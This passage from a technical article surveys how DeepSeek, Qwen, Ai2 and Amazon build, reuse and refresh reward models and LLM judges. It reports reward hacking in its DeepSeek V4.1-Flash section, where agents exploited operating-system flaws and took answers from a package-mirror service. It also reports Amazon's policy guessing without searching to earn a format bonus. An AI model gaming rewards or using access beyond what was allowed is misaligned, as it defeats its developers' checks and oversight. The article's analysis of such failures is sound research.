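With a lot of computing power at test time, the finished model reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, and a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. A verifier with serious gaps would probably have led to worse results, though competition problems cover only part of mathematics.

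DeepSeek soon reused DeepSeekMath-V2's dataset and "reward method" for proofs in Speciale, an experimental variant of V3.2. It did not necessarily reuse the verifier's weights.

### V4: the policy becomes the GenRM

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. DeepSeek again used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it dropped classic reward models and used the policy network itself as a generative reward model (GenRM), which scored answers using rubrics.

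DeepSeek devotes only one paragraph to the method. It implies roughly these steps:

1. The policy receives a prompt that has a rubric and writes a group of answers.
2. The same network receives the answers together with the rubric, reasons about them and scores them.
3. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), updates the policy according to how each score compares with the group's average.
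4. The network also trains with reinforcement learning on the task of judging, so that it gets better at step 2 as well as step 1.

The last step is the main difference from V3, which voted on its own answers but which DeepSeek doesn't mention training specifically as a judge. This step requires a reward for good judgments, which DeepSeek doesn't define. The reward probably depends on human labels, because DeepSeek says the method needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". NVIDIA's reward formula for Nano's GenRM is one way to define such a reward.

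DeepSeek presents the small number of annotations as an advantage over classic reward models, which it says need a great many. But V3 labelled all the pairs for DeepSeek's earlier R1 helpfulness model, so the advantage holds only over reward models trained on human labels.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 also critiques its own answers, so DeepSeek isn't alone in this approach.

GRPO makes it less likely that a policy will raise its score by becoming a lenient judge, because a point added to every answer in a group cancels out. And in ordinary GRPO, the reward for an answer changes the probability of the words in that answer, not of the words in the judgment. But answering and judging use the same weights, so training on one can still affect the other in unintended ways. Developers also can't treat a rising average score as a sign of progress, because the judge changes during training.

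### From specialists to the released model

The policy that graded itself was not quite the model DeepSeek released. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists, for example in mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning. The self-grading took place at this point. DeepSeek then replaced V3.2's final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, the method NVIDIA used to combine Ultra's teachers. DeepSeek trained V4 to minimise

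Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ).

Here π is the model in training, πᵢ is one of more than ten specialists, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gave that specialist. The formula doesn't include a grader, so the specialists' scores for their own answers influenced V4 only indirectly, as the GenRM's scores did with Ultra.

DeepSeek doesn't say whether the specialists graded only their own answers or whether one graded answers from others. It also doesn't say whether it distilled their skill at judging into V4. If it did, V4 could act as the first GenRM for the next generation; otherwise, the next specialists would have to learn to judge again.

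### Current skills, shared mistakes

Self-grading solves the problem that led NVIDIA to build a larger GenRM for Ultra, because the policy and its judge are the same model and therefore the same size. Anything the policy learns about a subject is immediately available for grading. Every update to the policy also updates the grader, so a developer can't keep an old grader by accident.

The judge can still go out of date if its human labels come from early in training, because it has learned to judge early answers. It may then need fresh labels, as Singhal and colleagues' reward models did. Sharing weights with the policy may reduce this need, but DeepSeek gives no evidence about how often it collected new labels.

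The larger concern is that a policy and its judge may make the same mistakes. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a question about a tax rule, and 12 contain the same mistake while four are right. A judge that makes the same mistake might give each wrong answer 5 points and each right answer 2. The average is 4.25, so the wrong answers score 0.75 above it and the right ones 2.25 below, and training makes the right answers rarer. Once all 16 answers contain the mistake and earn the same score, the updates stop, so training can't correct the error.

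A separate grader wouldn't always do better, because models trained on similar text share many misconceptions. But it has at least some chance of disagreeing with the policy, and so does a person. Rubrics can also bring in outside knowledge. If a tax expert writes the correct rule into the rubric, the judge only has to compare the answer with it. A rubric written by the same policy would probably contain the policy's own mistake. DeepSeek doesn't say who writes the rubrics, only that it "curated" the data.

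A belief that affects how a model writes also doesn't always affect how it judges. People often notice errors on rereading that they missed while writing, and DeepSeekMath-V2's prover improved its proofs by looking for problems in them. Checking one's own work seems most likely to help with careless slips and least likely to help with mistaken beliefs or matters of taste.

### The evidence for "highly robust scoring"

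DeepSeek says that combining the two roles produces "highly robust scoring" because the model uses its reasoning skills to judge. Its account of V4's post-training includes no direct test of this. It has no judging benchmark for V4, although DeepSeek published one for V3, and no comparison with a policy trained against a separate grader. It also has no graph like R1's to show whether any skill declined as the reward rose.

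DeepSeek does provide evidence about the finished model. In a blind comparison on 30 Chinese office tasks, human annotators rated V4-Pro as good as or better than Claude Opus 4.6 in 63% of cases. In DeepSeek's comparisons of everyday Chinese writing, V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 34.1%, and it won 77.5% of the time on creative writing quality. On the hardest writing prompts, it lost to Claude Opus 4.5 by 45.9% to 52.0%.

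No rule can score these tasks, so a badly flawed grader would probably have made the results visibly worse. But V4 also had a new architecture, more training data and new SFT examples, any of which could explain the results. The annotators found that V4-Pro sometimes overlooked formatting instructions and was weaker at condensing long texts. A grader that gave too little weight to brevity could cause the second fault, but so could many other things.

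In mathematics, V4 had a much stricter outside check. DeepSeek had the model write proofs in ordinary language and filter them by self-verification, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did. An agent then used the surviving proofs to guide formal ones in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam. If self-verification let a false proof through, Lean would still reject it. Essays and advice have no equivalent of Lean, and DeepSeek relied on V4's own judgment for tasks like these.

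DeepSeek could run the missing experiment by training two copies of one specialist, one with self-grading and one with a separate GenRM of the same size, and having people compare their answers at intervals. If self-grading reinforced shared mistakes, the self-grading copy's scores for its own answers would rise faster than people's ratings of them.

### V4.1-Flash: new tasks and no named grader

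In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a new model with 552 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) announces no new training algorithm and describes the post-training recipe as following established practice from V4. That description doesn't mention a GenRM or a reward model. Self-grading may well have continued as part of the V4 recipe, but DeepSeek doesn't confirm it.

The paper gives much more detail about verifiers because it credits nearly all of the improvement to better data and tasks. Each task consists of a problem, an environment and a system for checking the result. For coding tasks, one group of agents creates the task, several others try to solve it, an independent inspection agent looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes the problems the inspector finds. DeepSeek also trains the model to construct better tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty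 and correctness.

Whenever DeepSeek reuses one of these tasks in a new training run, it audits the task again, using the new attempts as evidence. DeepSeek thus refreshes its graders as a matter of policy, which makes sense because a stronger model may find a loophole that earlier ones missed. DeepSeek reports that its agents often attempted reward hacking. Some exploited recently disclosed flaws in the operating system's software, and some obtained answers from a service that stored copies of software packages. DeepSeek responded by restricting what the agents could access, as NVIDIA had done with Ultra.

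Another part of the reward depends on how much effort the user asks for, on a scale from 1 to 100. The model loses points for the length of its reasoning, and the size of the penalty follows

k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min)/τ),

where b is the requested effort, b_min is the lowest level used in training, k₀ is the penalty rate at that level and τ sets how quickly the rate falls. With invented values of b_min = 25 and τ = 25, the penalty per word at an effort of 50 is 37% of the full rate, and at 100 it is only 5%. The same response can therefore earn quite different rewards, depending on a number in the prompt. DeepSeek compares responses only with others at the same effort level, so the model isn't punished for thinking longer when the user asked for it.

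The last stage is again on-policy distillation, now with more than 40 teachers. DeepSeek says the best teacher for a subject may come from an earlier stage of the model's development and may have a different architecture. DeepSeek could therefore replace a grader in all new training and still pass on the old grader's preferences through a teacher it kept.

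## Qwen: an older model scores its successor

DeepSeek had V4 grade its own answers, so the grader was as new as the policy. For part of Qwen3's training in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team instead used a model from the previous generation, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score Qwen3's answers. The older model was worse than Qwen3 at most tasks, but the team gave it a reference answer to compare each response with, which made grading much easier.

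### Three kinds of reward

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the largest models. The first was SFT on long worked solutions, and the second was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with verifiers. The third used more SFT to teach the model to answer with or without reasoning first. The fourth, general reinforcement learning, covered more than 20 tasks, including following instructions, using tools and answering open-ended questions. Each task had its own scoring criteria, and Qwen used three kinds of reward in this stage.

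Some rewards came from rules, such as checks on format. The Qwen team says well-designed rules are precise and prevent reward hacking. That seems too optimistic for complex tasks, given that models NVIDIA and DeepSeek trained exploited their coding environments.

For other tasks, Qwen supplied a reference answer and prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score the policy's response against it. Qwen chose this method to avoid false negatives without requiring a strict format. For example, a rule that expects "1/2" might reject "0.5" or "half of them", but a model can recognise all three as the same answer.

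The remaining rewards came from a conventional reward model, which Qwen trained on human preference data. This model needs no reference answer, and Qwen used it to make Qwen3 more helpful and engaging on a broader range of requests.

Qwen doesn't specify which tasks used which kind of reward, or how it combined them if a task used more than one.

### How a reference answer helps an older judge

The table compares the judge with the finished Qwen3 flagship, which can answer directly or reason first.

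| Test | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-A22B, direct | Qwen3-235B-A22B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 18.9 | 40.1 | 85.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 30.7 | 35.3 | 70.7 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 61.8 | 80.4 | 84.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 81.2 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.1 | 83.2 | 83.4 |

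The judge only matched its successor at following instructions, although it used 72 billion parameters per token and the flagship used 22 billion. That made it more than three times as large as the policy by the measure used in NVIDIA's case. Parameter counts are evidently a poor guide to relative ability when the grader and the policy come from different generations.

A judge that can answer only half of a set of science questions can't reliably mark answers to them without help. For example, a satellite speeds up when thin air drags on it because drag lowers its orbit, and lower orbits are faster. A judge that assumes drag must slow a satellite down would mark this explanation wrong. If the judge has a reference answer with the correct explanation, it only has to check that the two agree, which takes careful reading but not much physics.

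*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) offers some experimental support for this. It tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as judges and gave them reference answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. Among the methods without prior reasoning, adding references made the 4-billion-parameter judge most accurate on chat, difficult chat and reasoning. But judges that reasoned before giving a verdict did better still. The judges tested were far smaller than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so reference answers may have helped more or less in Qwen3's training.

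If the reference answer is wrong, the judge will penalise correct answers. If the policy finds a better answer than the reference, the judge may not recognise it. And if the reference is one paragraph and the response is three pages, the judge has to assess most of the response with nothing to compare it to. All three problems probably get worse as the policy improves, so the references may need updating even if the judge doesn't.

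It therefore matters who wrote the references, but Qwen doesn't specify this when describing the stage. As with DeepSeek's rubrics, they would add little knowledge if the judge had written them.

### Did the older judge hold Qwen3 back?

Qwen measured the effect of general reinforcement learning on Qwen3-32B, the smaller of the two models that went through all four stages. With reasoning, the model's Arena-Hard score rose from 89.4 to 93.8, even though its judge scored only 81.2 on the same test. However, Arena-Hard measures chat, so the gain may have come from the reward model rather than the judge.

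The largest gains were on skills that rules or real tools can check. Scores rose from 70.4 to 85.5 for using tools and from 88.7 to 98.9 for switching reasoning on and off as requested. Scores in mathematics and programming fell slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4 on AIME 2024 and from 67.2 to 65.7 on LiveCodeBench. Both had fallen by similar amounts in the previous stage, SFT, which used no grader, so a judge misreading hard solutions may not be the cause. Qwen suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened specialised skills, and it accepted the loss.

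These results give no sign that the older judge did serious harm. They can't show whether a newer one would have done better, because Qwen doesn't report a run with a different judge.

Unlike a policy that grades itself, an older judge has fixed weights, so it gives the same response roughly the same score at the start and end of training. A rising average score is therefore better evidence of improvement than it would be with V4. It is less clear that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged Qwen3 independently. Qwen also used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of Qwen3's pre-training text, and Qwen3 may have learned some of its judge's errors from that text.

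Qwen also used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to help choose Qwen3's first post-training problems. The older model filtered out questions that were hard to verify and those it could already answer without step-by-step reasoning. Its failures helped identify problems from which a stronger model could still learn.

Qwen trained the six smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from the two larger ones instead of putting them through these four stages, so whatever the judge had rewarded could reach them indirectly. Qwen compared distillation with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code for its 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation scored 74.4 on AIME 2024 and took 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning scored 67.6 and took 17,920.

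### The reward model without a description

Qwen names the judge that used references, but its account of the rewards doesn't give the size or starting checkpoint of the reward model that worked without them. It also omits the number of comparisons, which models wrote the answers people compared, and whether the reward model was new or the one from Qwen2.5.

Age probably matters most for this grader. A reference answer can make up for gaps in an old judge's knowledge, but a reward model without one can use only what it learned from its preference data. If that data came from Qwen2.5's answers, the reward model had to score responses from a policy with a new base model and a new way of reasoning.

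Qwen had disclosed more about some earlier reward models. According to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the reward model for Qwen's first models started as a pre-trained Qwen model of the same size as the policy. Qwen first trained it on a large amount of comparison data and then fine-tuned it on better data.

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes the preference data in more detail than the reward model. Annotators ranked answers from Qwen models of several sizes. Qwen also made preference pairs automatically, for example by pairing a correct math solution with an incorrect one, or by running code against tests. During online training, the current policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst to form a pair for DPO. Qwen doesn't specify the reward model's size or starting checkpoint in its account of this stage.

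### Qwen2.5 and the trouble with benchmarks

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) is the most informative of Qwen's general reports on this subject. Qwen wrote labelling criteria for truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and lack of bias. The questions came from public data and from a harder private set. The answers came from Qwen checkpoints at various stages of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Both people and automated methods labelled the pairs of answers.

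Using checkpoints from several stages should help a reward model stay accurate as the policy changes. Qwen doesn't make clear whether all the checkpoints were from Qwen2.5 or some were from Qwen2, so it is uncertain how much of the data was on-policy.

Qwen also avoided using the reward model for tasks it graded badly. For mathematics, code, logic and instruction following, Qwen made about 150,000 pairs by checking answers against known solutions or running code, and trained on them with DPO. After that, it used the reward model in online reinforcement learning, but trained only on short prompts, partly because few reward models could give useful scores for very long ones.

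Qwen then compared its reward model, Qwen2.5-RM-72B, with three others on several benchmarks. The results depended heavily on the benchmark. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward came first on RewardBench with 94.1, and Athene-RM-70B came last with 88.3. On RMB, Athene came first with 74.0 and NVIDIA's model scored 64.6. Qwen's model scored 91.6 on RewardBench and 68.7 on RMB.

From repeated training experiments, Qwen concluded that these benchmarks "do not accurately predict the performance of the RL models" trained with the reward models. This agrees with later experiments by Malik and colleagues, in which some reward models with high benchmark scores failed to improve a policy. Qwen gives no figures for its own experiments, so the size of the problem is unknown. If Qwen is right, a developer deciding whether to replace an old reward model has to train a policy against both the old and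 the new one and compare the policies, because comparing benchmark scores isn't enough.

Qwen also used an older reward model in preparing Qwen2.5's pre-training data. It used Qwen2 models to write synthetic text, then filtered the text with a general reward model and with Qwen2-Math-RM-72B, the reward model for its previous mathematics models. This is a clear case of a reward model's weights being reused for a new generation, although here the reward model was used to select pre-training text, not to score the new model's answers.

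### Qwen2.5-Math: one reward model prepares the way for the next

Qwen's specialised mathematics models provide the most complete account of such a handover. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, cover two generations, Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math. The main steps were:

1. Qwen trained the first reward model, Qwen2-Math-RM, on 206,000 English problems. Each came with six answers from an intermediate version of Qwen2-Math.
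2. This reward model selected SFT examples for Qwen2-Math-Instruct and then scored its answers in reinforcement learning.
3. The finished Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct wrote new pre-training material for Qwen2.5-Math. With additional data from the web, books and code, the corpus grew from 700 billion tokens to more than a trillion.
4. The Qwen2-Math-Instruct models wrote solutions for another round of SFT data, and a reward model selected the best ones.
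5. Qwen trained a new reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM, on 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, each with six answers from Qwen2.5-Math.
6. The new reward model scored answers in the reinforcement learning that produced Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct.

It isn't certain which reward model selected the solutions in step 4. Yang and colleagues say that it was trained on data from large-scale sampling of Qwen2-Math-Instruct, whereas Qwen2-Math-RM was trained on data from an earlier, intermediate version. It could be Qwen2-Math-RM, loosely described, or another reward model made between the two generations. In either case, a reward model trained on the old generation's answers helped select the solutions that the new generation was trained to imitate.

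When selecting solutions to problems with known answers, Qwen kept only those that reached the right answer, then ranked them with the reward model. For synthetic problems without a known answer, Qwen used a weighted vote among the solutions to infer the most plausible answer before ranking. The older generation's mistakes were more likely to get through here, because nothing outside the models checked the result.

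The new reward model started from the new SFT model and learned mostly from the new generation's answers. Replacing this much was practical because Qwen didn't need people to compare the answers. It marked each answer right or wrong by its final result and dropped problems whose six answers were all right or all wrong. It also added answers from intermediate versions and models of other sizes so that the remaining problems wouldn't all be easy.

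If k of the six answers are right, there are k(6 − k) pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Qwen averaged the standard Bradley–Terry loss over these pairs. Averaging gives a problem with three right answers, which yields nine pairs, the same weight as a problem with one right answer, which yields five.

### A reward that limits the grader's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, Qwen combined the reward model with a verifier that compared the final answer with the correct one. The total reward was

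r = σ(0.5 · r_m) + (r_v − 1),

where r_m is the reward model's score and r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term always lies between 0 and 1. Correct answers therefore get a positive reward and wrong answers a negative one, whatever the reward model's score.

Suppose the reward model gives a correct solution −2 and a wrong one 4. The correct solution's final reward is σ(−1), or about 0.27, and the wrong one's is σ(2) − 1, or about −0.12. The reward model can change the order among correct solutions and among wrong ones, but it can't lift a wrong solution above a correct one.

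This is a good way to use a reward model that may be stale, because its errors can do only limited damage. The verifier's errors matter more. If it rejects a correct answer because of an unusual format, that solution ranks below every solution it accepts. The method also needs a known answer for each problem, so it wouldn't work for essays or advice.

Qwen trained policies of all sizes against the same reward model. It also tested how well a reward model could pick the best of eight solutions, compared with taking the most common answer. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct's average scores on seven English benchmarks, without tools.

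| Policy size | One solution | Most common of eight | Reward model's choice of eight | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.9 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 3.9 |
| 7 billion | 62.9 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| 72 billion | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 0.6 |

The reward model helped the smallest policy much more than the largest. On one benchmark, MMLU STEM, its choices for the largest policy scored 80.1, below both voting (84.9) and a single solution (80.8). Larger policies leave less room for improvement, which may explain part of the pattern. But the pattern also fits NVIDIA's concern that a reward model becomes less useful as the policy catches up with it.

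The 72-billion-parameter model's average score for a single solution rose from 65.7 in Qwen2-Math to 68.2 in Qwen2.5-Math. The base model, pre-training data and SFT examples changed along with the reward model, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the new reward model.

### WorldPM: a reusable starting point

In May 2025, researchers at Qwen and Fudan University described another way to carry work from one reward model to the next. In *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), they trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The better answer in each pair was the one with more net votes from users. The resulting models are meant as starting checkpoints, which developers then fine-tune on their own preference data. Qwen's first reward models in 2023 had a similar preliminary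 stage.

Starting from WorldPM helped most when the later preference data was scarce. With about 7,000 comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one coding test from 70.5% to 78.8%. With 800,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gain on the same test was 0.1 points. A developer could therefore use such a checkpoint to refresh its reward model with fewer new labels.

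More forum data steadily improved WorldPM's ability to spot flawed answers, and the largest model also got better at recognising correct ones. But WorldPM's agreement with subjective preferences soon stopped improving. The model came to rely less on length and formatting, while some human and AI judges continued to favour them, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this conflict over style explains the lack of improvement.

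Qwen's researchers also used WorldPM in internal training, where it improved results on in-house tests by 4% to 8%. They don't name a released model that benefited when they introduce this result. The timing would have allowed Qwen to use WorldPM for models after Qwen3. Because WorldPM started from Qwen2.5, those newer models would then have had a grader built on an older base model. This kind of mismatch may have hurt training in the experiments by Malik and colleagues.

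### The 2026 releases

Qwen has released several generations since then. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark paper from August, tests Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7, and Alibaba launched Qwen3.8 the same month.

When Alibaba previewed the largest version of Qwen3.8 in July, it said the model had 2.4 trillion parameters but gave no other technical specifications, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). At the launch on 3 August, Alibaba added that the model uses 95 billion parameters at a time. In *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*, the Zhejiang Daily reporter 祝 (2026) also wrote that Qwen had scaled up reinforcement learning across real environments and computing power. The article doesn't mention what scored the model's work in those environments.

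Tasks in real environments often have a built-in check, such as whether a program runs, so Qwen may now rely more on verifiers than it did for Qwen3. But this is a guess from one sentence in a news article. Launch coverage rarely describes graders, so finding out whether Qwen now discloses less about them would require comparing the technical reports and model cards for each release.

Alibaba released the weights of the Qwen3.8 series on 15 August, as 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴正式开源Qwen3.8系列模型* reported. Other developers also use Qwen's open models as graders. For example, NVIDIA built its first Nemotron 3 GenRMs on a Qwen3 model, and Ai2 has used a Qwen model as a judge.

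## Ai2 and Amazon: graders borrowed from other developers

NVIDIA built its first Nemotron 3 graders on a Qwen checkpoint but trained them on preference data it chose. Amazon and the research institute Ai2 went further and used other companies' finished models as graders. Ai2 publishes its training data and code, so outsiders can check its choices.

### Tülu 3: an OpenAI model labels the answers

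Ai2 made Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It trained them with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the preference labels.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made preference pairs by collecting answers to each prompt from four models drawn at random from a pool of 22. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Some pairs included an answer from Tülu 3 itself, and this on-policy data improved the results.

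Ai2 also tested whether the choice of judge mattered, by having five judges label answers to the same 10,000 prompts and training a policy with DPO on each set of labels. The policies' average scores over 12 tests ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Some of these differences may be noise, because changing just the random seed in an 8-billion-parameter fine-tuning run could move the average by 0.3 points. Ai2 chose GPT-4o mainly because it was convenient, cheap and fast, but labels from Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Ai2 could keep, produced a policy that scored almost the same, at 57.2.

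Ai2 also refreshed the older public datasets HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref. It kept their prompts but replaced the answers and labels with new ones from its own pipeline. Policies trained on the new versions did better. Because the answers and labels changed together, it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

Ai2's final data mix also beat the original UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the 70-billion one. Lambert and colleagues suspect the gap was wider for the larger model because weaker models had written most of UltraFeedback's answers. If so, old preference data becomes less useful sooner when the policy being trained is stronger.

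### A reward model that gave no rewards

For the last stage, Ai2 replaced the reward model with verifiers, programs that check answers, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy earned 10 points for each answer that passed and none otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered school and competition mathematics and instructions that a program could check.

Ai2 still trained a reward model, but used its weights as the starting point for another model, the *value function*. The training algorithm, PPO, uses the value function to predict the reward while the answer is still incomplete, then updates the policy according to how far the actual reward differs from the prediction. If the value function predicts 6 points, a correct answer counts as 4 points better than expected and a wrong one as 6 points worse.

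Starting the value function from the reward model worked better than starting it from the DPO model, at least in tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But when Ai2 added the reward model's scores to the verifier's reward, the policy did worse on GSM8K and its average results became noisier. GPT-4o's preferences had shaped the reward model, but they probably had little influence through the value function, because it kept learning from the verifiers' rewards.

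Ai2's list of released models shows the same reward model for the 405-billion-parameter version as for the two smaller ones. This documents that Ai2 reused reward-model weights across several policies, in a role where an outdated reward model can do little harm.

The verifiers raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and its average over all tests from 64.4 to 64.8. Its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Some runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other tests, and average scores generally fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. A policy can overoptimise against an accurate verifier too, because the verifier measures only part of what makes a model good.

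### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Ai2 used a similar recipe for OLMo 2, whose base models it had trained itself. The appendix to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists outside models that wrote answers for the preference pairs, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The list doesn't identify the judge. If Ai2 again used GPT-4o to label the pairs, GPT-4o was rating some of its own answers. The appendix also gives settings for training a reward model to initialise the value function, so Ai2 kept that practice when it changed base models.

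For Olmo 3, Ai2 again used OpenAI's GPT models to judge answers, but made sure that the chosen answer in each pair was much better than the rejected one. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), these pairs "significantly outperform the OLMo 2 preference data".

The Tülu 3 method shows why contrast between answers can matter. Suppose one answer is rated 5, 5, 4 and 4, an average of 4.5, and another averages 4.25. The label for that pair depends on a single point in one of the four ratings. As the models in a pool improve, such near-ties probably become more common, and a dataset made by the same method becomes less informative even if the judge is just as good.

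Ai2 combined the GPT-judged pairs with pairs made by *delta learning*, in which the developer pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's and assumes the stronger model's is better. This method needs no judge, although the developer still has to decide which model is stronger. The two kinds of pairs improved different skills, and Ai2 got the best overall results by using both.

Ai2 also limited how much the answers in a pair differed in length. This lowered benchmark scores right after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning, so a developer judging the new preference data by DPO scores alone would have rejected the better version.

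### Rufus-Air: borrowed graders at almost every stage

Amazon published its training recipe in *Rufus-Air* in September 2026 (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model from Z.ai that uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters per token. Amazon commissioned no new human labels. It applied supervised fine-tuning on public datasets, then trained the model in seven stages of reinforcement learning.

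| Stage | What scored the answers | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers | Hugging Face's Math-Verify, public puzzle generators and text matching |
| Coding | Tests | Four sets of programming problems, including one from Olmo 3 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a judge | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote checks, and Amazon calls the judge only "a teacher LLM" |
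| General agent tasks | Programs that check the final result | A public collection, with changes by Amazon |
| Coding agent tasks | Tests | Three public collections |
| Web search | A judge with a reference answer | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B |
| Open-ended requests | A reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from the AI developer Skywork |

Amazon put the stages with the most exploitable rewards towards the end to limit how long the policy trained against them. For the same reason, DeepSeek had used R1's preference reward models only in the last 400 steps.

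Even the search judge, which had the correct answers, gave inconsistent scores when it graded the same answer repeatedly. Amazon used Qwen3-32B for this role because the judge had to score 512 attempts at every step, and it used a stronger judge for evaluation. The policy also learned to guess without searching to collect a separate bonus for putting the final answer in the required format. Amazon could fix this without replacing the judge, by removing the bonus and requiring at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward.

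### Training against Skywork's reward model

Amazon used Skywork's reward model for the final stage because it was openly available, which made the recipe easier to reproduce. That doesn't explain why Amazon chose this version. It scored 78.4 on *RewardBench 2*, while a Skywork model of the same size built on Llama 3.1 came first with 84.1. The version Amazon chose did worst on precise instruction following, where it scored 50.0 and guessing would score 25.

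During training, Amazon found that the borrowed reward model couldn't reliably assess complex instructions or agent tasks, so it left such prompts out. When it used prompts from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at science and following instructions. Amazon settled on 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's older HH-RLHF dataset. It had filtered out faulty examples because training on the unfiltered set made the policy worse at coding and following instructions.

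Amazon also added a length penalty because answers had grown longer in earlier training without becoming more useful. The penalty lowered positive scores for overlong answers and left negative scores unchanged.

This rule depends on where the reward model puts zero. Suppose two overlong answers score 3 and −3, and the penalty is 1 point. The first drops to 2 and the second stays at −3. If another reward model scored every answer 10 points higher, it would rank them the same way, but both overlong answers would lose a point. A developer that switches to a newer reward model therefore has to recheck such a penalty.

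The released model comes from iteration 29 of this stage. Chang and colleagues don't explain why they stopped there. At 768 prompts per batch, 29 iterations would use about 22,000 prompts, less than a third of the set. During the run, Amazon tracked scores on separate prompts from the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2, but those scores also came from Skywork's reward model. Amazon could therefore use them to check whether the policy did well on new prompts, but not whether it was exploiting the reward model.

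The finished model had a more independent test, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

| Arena-Hard v2 | Before this stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.06 | 89.05 |
| Creative writing | 38.56 | 52.97 |

The gains are large, and they are less likely to come from exploiting errors peculiar to Skywork's reward model, because a different company's model judged them. The two graders could still both favor some style, and Amazon doesn't report human comparisons for this stage. Other skills barely changed. The score on the instruction-following test IFBench, for example, went from 80.0 to 80.7. In creative writing, Rufus-Air still trailed Z.ai's own version of GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 60.3. Amazon says it hasn't tried a reward model tuned for style.

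### Refreshing a grader that somebody else built

When a developer borrows a grader, someone else decides when to release a new version and what it rewards. Skywork's reward model dates from 2025, before Amazon trained Rufus-Air, so its preference data can't include Rufus-Air's answers. Amazon could work around the reward model's errors by changing the prompts and the length penalty. To correct them, Amazon would have to collect preference data and retrain the reward model, or wait for Skywork to do so.

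A developer can keep downloaded weights indefinitely but may lose access to a model that runs on its owner's servers. When Ai2 updated the UltraFeedback method, some of the models that had written the original answers, such as WizardLM, were no longer accessible. Ai2 used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o for the labels, which makes the labelling easier to repeat for as long as OpenAI offers that version.

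Borrowing makes a grader easy to replace, since the developer can try a new one as soon as it comes out. But the developer may know little about what changed, and the prompts, penalties and stopping point that suited the old grader may not suit the new one.

Ai2 trained some of the reward models in *RewardBench 2* on Tülu 3's preference data and released several of the paper's models. A developer that downloads one trained on this data may inherit GPT-4o's preferences, even if it has never used GPT-4o.

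### Picking answers is easier than training on scores

In *RewardBench 2*, policies did poorly when the reward model came from a different starting checkpoint than the policy or had trained on different prompts. The paper also reports an easier test, in which reward models only had to pick an answer. The supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B generated 16 answers to each prompt. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it rated highest, and the researchers scored the selected answers.

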